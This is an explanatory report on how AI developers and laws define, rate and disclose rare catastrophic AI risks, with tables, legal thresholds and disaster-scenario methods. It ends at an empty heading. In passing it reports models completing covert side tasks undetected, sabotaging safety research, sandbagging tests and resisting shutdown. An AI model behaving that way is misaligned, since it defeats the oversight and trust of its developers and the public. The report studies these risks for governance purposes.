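# How AI Developers Disclose Rare but Catastrophic Risks in Their Safety Frameworks

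## What a disclosure of catastrophic AI risk is, and why rare events make it hard

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents in which they name the catastrophes those models might cause, judge how likely each one is and describe what they are doing to prevent it. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Misalignment means an AI system acting on aims or in ways its developer did not intend and would reject. The wording shows that the assessed risk has risen, which Anthropic attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. But it gives no probability, period of time or amount of harm, so one reader could reasonably take "low" to mean one chance in fifty and another one in a million.

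The ratings "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse, even for the people who write them. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary rated the alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low". The error would have been easier to spot if the ratings had been numerical probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

### The documents

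A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI models. In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. It then tests new models for that capability and commits to safeguards if a model comes close. Safeguards include filters, monitors, limits on access and other measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, describes a further check in which the developer assesses whether the risk remaining after safeguards is small enough to deploy the model or train it further. A framework is a plan and contains rather little information about how large any risk is today.

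A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer applies its framework and states how large it thinks each risk now is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers all of the company's models, including those that only its own staff use, and the monitoring and security around them. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It rated both sabotage by its own models and the use of those models to make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Its rating for novel chemical or biological weapons was "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic supports each rating with a long argument. In the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment rating rests on a chain of claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely,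 and that safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate the harm if such misalignment exists. Outsiders can write risk reports too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with the participation of all four companies.

A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, of which about thirty concern the catastrophic risks in the framework. Much of the rest covers topics such as coding benchmarks, honesty and child safety. Anthropic uses the card to record whether the new model changes the assessment of catastrophic risk in the latest risk report.

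Some developers also keep a separate compliance framework to satisfy particular laws. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI has added a Frontier Governance Framework to its older Preparedness Framework for much the same purpose. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it separates the two documents to keep the policy focused on the risks it ranks highest, instead of expanding it to meet every legal obligation. As a result, "catastrophic risk" can mean different things in different documents. In its February risk report, Anthropic uses the term in a plain sense, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory definitions to the compliance documents.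 A reader who applies one document's definition to another will misidentify which event the developer thinks improbable.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a beta version of its framework later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies as of December 2025. All twelve include deployment safeguards, but only eight set conditions under which the developer would halt development.

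Legislators then built on the companies' voluntary frameworks, which *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU's requirements began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Large developers in California must now publish a framework and comply with it.

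Anthropic's policy, the oldest voluntary framework, had gone through eight versions by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.0, released in February 2026, the company dropped its implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that a developer who stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. It also introduced the risk reports. Williams and Freund came to think this defensible, but they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. When a developer no longer promises to stop at a given line, disclosure matters more because outsiders have to judge from its reports whether it should have stopped.

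### Who reads a disclosure

Regulators read these documents to decide whether to investigate a developer, demand stronger safeguards or leave it alone. Emergency planners decide what to stock, whom to train and which failures to rehearse, so the size and speed of an event may matter more to them than a precise estimate of its likelihood. Customers such as hospitals and electricity companies decide whether to build the model into their systems. The public decides, mostly through politics, whether to tolerate the activity at all. The developer's staff decide whether to object. At Anthropic, employees with regular clearance can read the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy through an anonymous channel.

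Researchers want reasoning they can test, and how much they can test depends on their access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the August report and much other non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second judgment is of some use to a regulator, and the rating "low" would not have revealed it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the risk report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, although it redacted nothing.

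### The basic terms

Likelihood is the probability of a stated event over a stated period, and severity is the amount of harm it would cause. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. For example, a 1-in-100 chance per year of an accident that kills 200 people has an expected harm of two deaths a year. Anthropic reasons this way in a footnote to its February report. If sabotage by AI models raised the probability of a global catastrophe by 50%, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe without sabotage.

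Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, and an estimate of it can be no better than the evidence that the safeguards work. Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to what other developers' systems already pose. If five developers have equally dangerous models on the market, withdrawing any one of them would hardly change what a criminal can do. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the five together have created considerable risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" when developers measure themselves against a baseline that shifts with other developers' systems. Anthropic deals with this problem in its February report by addressing both marginal risk and "absolute" risk, the level that would result if every developer had models and practices like its own.

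Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a likelihood estimate is. Two people may both put an event at 1 in 1,000, one after studying decades of records and the other after an afternoon's discussion, and a reader ought to treat their estimates differently. "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" states likelihood and confidence separately. The September 2026 rating combines them, since it raised the likelihood from "very low" to "low" because confidence had fallen. The change may well be right, since the true probability can be much further above a near-zero estimate than below it, but a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the danger grew or the evidence got worse.

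Expected harm has a limitation of its own, which a comparison of two imaginary hazards brings out.

| | Frequent hazard | Rare hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence in 30 years | about 96% | about 1 in 33,000 |

Both hazards have an expected harm of one death a year. After thirty years, the frequent hazard will have struck about three times, and anyone can compare that record with the estimate. The rare hazard will almost certainly not have struck, and the same would be true if its real chance were a hundred times higher. An estimate of 1 in 10 can be too low by a factor of ten at most, since no probability exceeds one, but an estimate of one in a million could be too low by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing for decades. The expected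 harm would then be a thousand deaths a year.

If a hazard is frequent but each event causes only about ten casualties, local hospitals can cope, and a developer could reasonably publish the rate, the trend and the cost of reducing it. A tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely and very severe outcome. A rate alone would be close to useless here, because readers need to know how the event could happen, how the developer estimated the rate, how far to trust that estimate, and what the early signs would be.

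### Three difficulties

The most obvious difficulty is the lack of a track record. Nuclear engineers can often start from components' past failure rates. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that AI developers mostly cannot, so their estimates tend to be qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from experts. Developers are also trying to assess risks from capabilities that no model has yet.

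No one can repeat a catastrophe to measure how often it occurs, so developers test parts of it, and it is uncertain what those results imply about the whole. One of Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5.1 asked whether the model could design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. The model met all five grading criteria for one pathogen in ten. Anthropic added that it increasingly doubts whether such results meaningfully indicate that the designs would work biologically, and that it plans to retire the test. The models being tested also keep changing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for the 5.1 models.

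The remaining difficulty is the adaptive adversary, a person, group or AI system that changes its behaviour in response to defences or disclosures. Aviation safety deals mainly with unintended failures, which don't become more likely when an airline publishes its inspection schedule. But a criminal who learns which requests a filter blocks can try others, so publishing a risk estimate may change the risk. The adversary could also be the model itself. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can hide what it does, its good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence that it is safe.

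### How a disclosure can fail

This matters because people act on these documents, and a disclosure can falsely reassure them. In February 2026, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons, among its protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report revealed that those filters had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, which readers in February could not have known.

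A disclosure can also alarm people without helping them if it gives only the possibility of a catastrophe, which an emergency planner can't act on. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned in its prospectus that its technology "could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity" (The Irish Times, *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’*, 2026). It also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026). These warnings don't contradict a rating of "low", because they concern what could happen and the rating concerns how likely it is.

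A disclosure may also contain nothing that can be checked. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the current risk reports, concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains this as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, which only replaces one adjective with another. Years without a catastrophe would be consistent with the claim, but strictly speaking a catastrophe would be too, because the report did not call the risk negligible.

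From here on, this report illustrates these problems with an example in which a criminal group uses an AI model to black out a regional electricity grid. The group, the model and all the numbers about them are invented.

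## Setting the severity line and the tolerable likelihood

Before a developer can describe or estimate a risk, it has to decide which harms are bad enough to count and how likely they may become before it has to act. The severity line is the amount of harm above which a law or framework treats an outcome as catastrophic. The risk tolerance is the highest likelihood of a given harm that the developer or a regulator will accept. American state laws set the severity line but no risk tolerance. The European Union's code leaves both largely to the developer, though the developer must commit to its criteria before it decides on a release.

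### What the laws require

American disclosures now start from the definition in SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

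- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information already public in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

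These conditions matter as much as the figures. A thousand AI-assisted frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but they would not be a single incident. In the invented blackout example, a criminal group that directs the model step by step is arguably providing human oversight, so the attack might fall outside the definition even if it killed hundreds of people. The same attack would meet the definition if the model carried it out on its own. The property figure also fits a blackout poorly, because the largest cost may be lost business. A developer that covers only risks that meet California's definition could leave this scenario out and still comply, so readers need to know which definition it used.

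The casualty threshold was a political choice. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will probably stay the same for some time.

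SB 53 defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material", and neither word implies a numerical likelihood. In American securities law, courts since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson* have judged whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. If they read SB 53 in the same way, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of sixty injuries was not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that New York's RAISE Act originally covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Almost no tail risk would have met that stricter test, because an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance is not probable.

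SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to have a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They file summaries about internal use confidentially. None of these duties requires developers to give a probability.

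The law also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This could encourage developers to be vague, because the state's lawyers can compare "1 in 10,000 a year" with the calculations behind it but would find it very hard to prove that "low" is false. The exception reduces that incentive somewhat, since a developer who publishes an honest estimate with its reasoning has a defence if the estimate turns out to be wrong. It would give less protection to a developer who wrote "low" because the internal number looked bad.

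New York has since adopted California's definition. The amending bill, as printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), also contains the same ban on misleading statements, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of their approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

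Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the ban on misleading statements. An auditor would therefore have grounds to ask whether "low" was a fair description, although the act gives no number to compare it with.

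The European Union's rules go much further into method. Developers can choose to follow the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a way of demonstrating that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter has no casualty figure. It concerns "systemic" risks, a category that always includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, the developer works through the following steps:

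1. It writes scenarios in which the harm comes about.
2. It models the risk, building on those scenarios.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
4. It compares the risk with acceptance criteria from its own framework, normally a ladder of risk tiers, and adds a safety margin for weak tests, past errors in similar assessments and safeguards that attackers might get round.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. In its report to the AI Office it justifies that finding and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

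A developer can complete all five steps without producing or publishing a numerical risk estimate. The EU AI Office accepts a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, but also a single word such as "moderate". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level, but they are based on what the model can do. Developers may include risk estimates in them but don't have to.

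The Code requires a forecast that the American laws do not. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and explain their assumptions. The forecast is about capability, not harm, but it will be clear within a year or two whether it was right. If a developer is repeatedly surprised by its own models, readers have reason to doubt its other estimates.

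CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that under the Code, developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but they have to define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't adjust that level when a release is due. They can still revise the framework between releases, provided they record how and why.

### The developers' own lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document published in May 2026, sets the line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI warns there that the two documents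 may define catastrophe differently.

The difference is large enough that an attack that killed 500 people and did $20 billion of damage would be far above the line in one document and well below it in the other. The compliance document also departs slightly from the statute, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and maimed 300 would cross California's line but not the one OpenAI wrote down. This is probably a loose paraphrase, since OpenAI also says it uses the California law's definition of catastrophic risk, but a disclosure should copy such a definition exactly.

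Moving the severity line changes the reported likelihood even if the model stays the same. For many hazards, large events are rarer than small ones. Suppose the yearly chance of an event is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so that an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely. Raising the line from 50 deaths to 2,000 then makes the reported likelihood forty times smaller. A developer who rates a risk as "low" under the higher line tells readers little about the chance of an event that kills 100 people. It would be better to give the likelihood at several levels, such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, which would also let readers apply whichever law or framework concerns them.

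Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives no general figure, but it does offer some comparisons. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. This comparison is easy to understand and makes the order of magnitude clear, but it is hard to apply to an event that kills a hundredth as many people yet brings down a government.

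A severity line based on deaths would miss some sabotage by AI models. A model that quietly falsifies the results of safety research, for instance, causes no immediate casualties. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic therefore treats sabotage as severe if it could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by about half, such as from 2% to 3%.

This method lets a developer compare an indirect harm with a direct one, which a count of casualties can't do. But readers can't tell how large an increase in risk is unless they know the starting chance. If that chance is 1 in 10, raising it by half adds 5 percentage points, which is an enormous harm. If it is 1 in 100,000, the same proportional increase adds only 1 in 200,000. A developer who uses this method should publish its starting estimate, even as a wide range, and say what period it covers.

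### Which risks the selection criteria leave out

Developers also use criteria to choose which severe risks to assess closely, and these criteria can exclude a tail risk before anyone has estimated its likelihood. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the harm must reach the severity line. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure capabilities that correspond closely to the potential for the harm.

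A harm can be "net new" even if a similar one has happened before. State hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015, but a blackout by an ordinary criminal group could still qualify because the attacker is different. The condition on measurement excludes more. OpenAI puts several capabilities that don't meet its criteria into "Research Categories", which it studies without setting full thresholds. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, undermine its safeguards, and deliberately do badly on safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Help with nuclear and radiological weapons is also in these categories, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

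There is a good case for requiring measurement. OpenAI's framework promises stronger safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. If no test can show whether a model has crossed it, the company can't know when the promise applies and outsiders can't tell whether it was kept. A category without a test may also take up a lot of staff time and produce only a general statement of concern. Excluded risks can still get attention. If a model reaches a high level in a tracked capability, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, and if it suspects sandbagging, it may assume that the model is more capable than the tests showed.

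But the measurability criterion works badly for risks that interfere with measurement. A model that is good at hiding its abilities in tests is dangerous partly because developers can't measure them well. Good tests are also hardest to build for the events with the least data, so a list of measurable risks will tend to omit rare catastrophes. It therefore makes sense to require measurability for an automatic threshold, but not for disclosure. A developer that sets thresholds only for risks it can test can still list the severe risks it left out, explain why it omitted each one, and state what it would need to assess them.

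The law has already had some effect here. OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of control as a whole, and also harmful manipulation, which is in neither of the Preparedness Framework's lists. OpenAI describes its tiers for manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control, as exploratory, which is honest and more useful to a regulator than saying nothing.

Anthropic selects risks mainly by combining potential damage with likelihood, sometimes through rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes through informal reasoning. It also requires a clear role for AI, and it gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past unless there are specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern. This historical check guards against far-fetched scenarios, but it will always count against a catastrophe that has never happened, so such a catastrophe's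 priority depends heavily on how seriously Anthropic takes the exception. Anthropic also gives more weight to preventing threats that would come with little warning, which favours tail risks.

The result is the four priorities rated in the February report, which concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research. A criminal attack on an electricity grid does not fit neatly under any of them, although Anthropic separately monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks directly. An electricity company that compared the two developers' ratings without checking which risks each developer rates could easily mistake the lack of a cyberattack rating from Anthropic for a sign that the risk is low.

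### How likely is too likely

A usable tolerance specifies an event, a period and a probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) suggests that developers could express it as a limit on the probability of either a given amount of harm or a specific scenario. For example, a developer might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to over 1,000 deaths, or at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a criminal group uses its model to black out a region for a week.

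A limit on the likelihood of a given amount of harm covers every way that harm could happen, including ways nobody has thought of, but checking it requires adding up the risk from all of them. A limit on the likelihood of a single scenario is easier to check. However, a developer could meet ten such limits of 1 in 1,000 each and still face a combined risk of nearly 1 in 100 if the scenarios are independent. It could also split a scenario that exceeds the limit into two that don't. Scenario limits therefore need to be paired with a limit on the combined risk.

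Nuclear regulation shows how such limits can fit together. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Americans then had about 5 chances in 10,000 of dying in an accident each year, so the goal amounts to about 1 in 2 million a year. No one can observe a probability that small, so the regulator also uses more practical benchmarks, including a yearly chance of severe core damage of no more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor. Engineers can work towards this benchmark because it is tied to the goal. AI developers' capability thresholds are something like these benchmarks, but the developers have not said what level of public risk the thresholds should achieve.

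Britain combines numerical limits with a duty to keep reducing risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts have long taken this to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as normally intolerable, whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, it usually seeks no further action. Between these limits, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable.

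Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It saves half a life a year on average. If the developer values a life at $10 million, the benefit is $5 million a year, and the safeguard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the developer may still have to pay for it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

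This rule is attractive for disclosure because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to list the safeguards it considered and rejected, with their costs. Anthropic makes a looser promise, to explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. A developer could pass that test while refusing a cheap safeguard, because large benefits can outweigh a risk it didn't need to take. The British rule is still difficult to apply to AI, because the developer must estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. But judging that a filter halves a risk may be easier than estimating the risk itself.

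### Whether extinction breaks the arithmetic

All these methods weigh likelihood against severity, and some people object that this is useless when the harm could include human extinction. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm. A developer with a 1-in-10 chance of causing extinction would have the same expected harm as one with a 1-in-a-billion chance, and a safeguard that made extinction a thousand times less likely would appear to achieve nothing.

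That result is a reason to avoid using an infinite number, but not to ignore likelihood, since nearly everyone who fears extinction would prefer a smaller chance of it. Someone who thinks no other harm is comparable can rank options by the probability of extinction and consider other harms only to break ties, so the estimate of likelihood matters more to them than to anyone else.

A developer can also treat the severity of extinction as finite. About 8 billion people are alive, so a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million has an expected harm of about 8,000 deaths a year. Including future generations could raise this figure many thousands of times, depending on how many people would otherwise live and how much their lives should count now. The objection has some force here, because the total would depend mostly on a philosophical assumption on which reasonable readers disagree, and very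 little on what the developer had learned about its model. A developer should therefore give the probability of extinction separately rather than include it in a total for expected harm.

Developers can set a tolerable likelihood for extinction without settling any of this. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. A yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 would therefore exceed the limit that Britain normally applies to a single member of the public living near a factory, even without counting the other 8 billion people or their descendants. That limit is a ceiling, and there are strong arguments for setting the tolerance much lower.

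### Which developers state a number

The following table sets the laws and the two developers' documents beside the British regulator's guideline for industrial accidents with many deaths.

| Document | Severity line | Accepted likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | No number; covers "foreseeable and material" risks |
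| EU Code of Practice | No figure | The developer's own criteria, fixed in advance |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | No number; "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | No number; a "strong argument" for safety |
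| Health and Safety Executive | 50 or more deaths in one event | No more than 1 in 5,000 a year |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states a maximum probability of catastrophe that it would accept. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but can't guarantee that it will. A reader might take "significantly" to mean a 10% increase in likelihood or a tripling.

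xAI did set numbers in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, including a requirement that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That limit is clear and anyone with access can test it, but it concerns the model's behaviour and not the resulting harm. If each attempt succeeded independently with a chance of 1 in 20, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answer enables, which the limit does not address.

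Developers have understandable reasons for avoiding a numerical tolerance. Their estimates are uncertain, a published number could be used against them in court, and a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer. Uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about estimates, but a tolerance expresses how much risk the developer thinks it may impose on other people, so the developer can choose it before it has any data. The number would also show how good the evidence has to be. If the tolerance is 1 in 5,000 a year, tests that can only rule out a risk above 1 in 100 are not enough to justify a release, however well the model did on them.

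## Choosing and writing the scenarios

A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year is only useful if everyone knows which event it covers. "A cyberattack" could mean a stolen password or a nationwide blackout, and nobody can estimate its likelihood or prepare for it until the event is defined more narrowly. Disaster planners define events by writing scenarios. A scenario describes a chain of events that leads to a specified harm, and in an AI developer's disclosure the chain starts with something a model can do or might do. Planners don't expect that exact chain to occur, but they use it to work out how many generators, hospital beds or trained staff an event of that kind would require.

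### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) has 95 entries on the emergencies that could do the country most damage. This latest edition, published on 14 July, is the public version of an internal assessment. The officials responsible for each risk must write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of the event that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. An internal guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, asks for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on evidence such as intelligence reports, data and historical precedent. The same standard applies to every risk so that officials don't compare the worst flood they can imagine with an average heatwave.

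Officials then score each scenario from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. According to the UK government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition bases the likelihood of an attack on the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The last two columns of this table convert the register's bands into rough yearly chances.

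| Score | Chance over the whole period | Accidents and natural hazards, per year | Attacks, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1 in 2,500 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 1 in 18 | Above 1 in 7 |

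This scale works well for a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, which the government rates as catastrophic and gives a 5% to 25% chance, but badly for tail risks. An attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 gets a score of 1, and so does one with a chance of 1 in a million, so the score doesn't show whether a risk meets the Health and Safety Executive's guideline of 1 in 5,000. An AI developer that borrowed the scale might put nearly all its catastrophic risks in the bottom band.

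The register treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure rather than a sudden event. The government assesses it separately, as one of 26 chronic risks in its *Chronic risks analysis*. Officials who write scenarios for sudden events must also show how AI could make those events worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied by pointing to AI's place among the chronic risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide to the July edition describes new entries on data infrastructure, water systems and digital failures, but none on loss of control.

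Considering AI within other emergencies makes sense, since a hospital without power needs the same generators whatever caused the blackout. But the government doesn't score chronic risks on the same impact scale as sudden ones, so nobody has to write down how bad a sudden AI catastrophe could be. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised the 2023 register for leaving AI out of its sudden risks. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes five scenarios for AI in 2030 that the government issued in July 2026. They concern how the technology might develop, so they are useful for testing policies but don't give emergency planners an event to prepare for.

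### An earthquake worked out in detail

For a few hazards, planners have written scenarios much more detailed than a register entry. *The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008) describes the effects of an invented magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault in California. The US Geological Survey (USGS) led the work. Geologists based the details of the earthquake partly on the strain stored in the fault, and worked out how far the ground might move. Seismologists and computer scientists modelled the shaking, and engineers used those models to estimate the damage. According to a later summary, *The ShakeOut scenario* (2011), more than 300 scientists and engineers contributed, and the work included 18 special studies.

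They concluded that the earthquake would kill about 1,800 people, injure 50,000 and cost $213 billion. *A Hypothetical Disaster Comes to Life* (2008), from the federal earthquake programme NEHRP, points out that these figures would have been higher without programmes to strengthen older buildings. California then used the scenario for its largest earthquake drill, in November 2008, according to the Natural Hazards Center's *Shakeout Scenario Supplementary Reports*.

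Different specialists handled each step, so an engineer could dispute the number of collapsed buildings without disputing the geology. AI developers could divide their scenarios the same way. They have no evidence as good as measurements of a fault for the early steps, such as whether a criminal would try an attack and whether a model would help. But the later steps often have little to do with AI, so developers can ask other specialists about them. Electricity companies and hospitals, for example, know a great deal about what happens when the power fails.

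Jones and colleagues warned that the earthquake they modelled "may never happen" and that the next very damaging one could easily be on another fault, but they still expected the lessons to apply to many other events. That is reasonable for earthquakes, which damage buildings, roads and water pipes in similar ways wherever they strike. AI developers should be more careful about generalising from one scenario, since they may learn little about sabotage by a model from a scenario about a criminal using it.

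### A bomb in Atlanta

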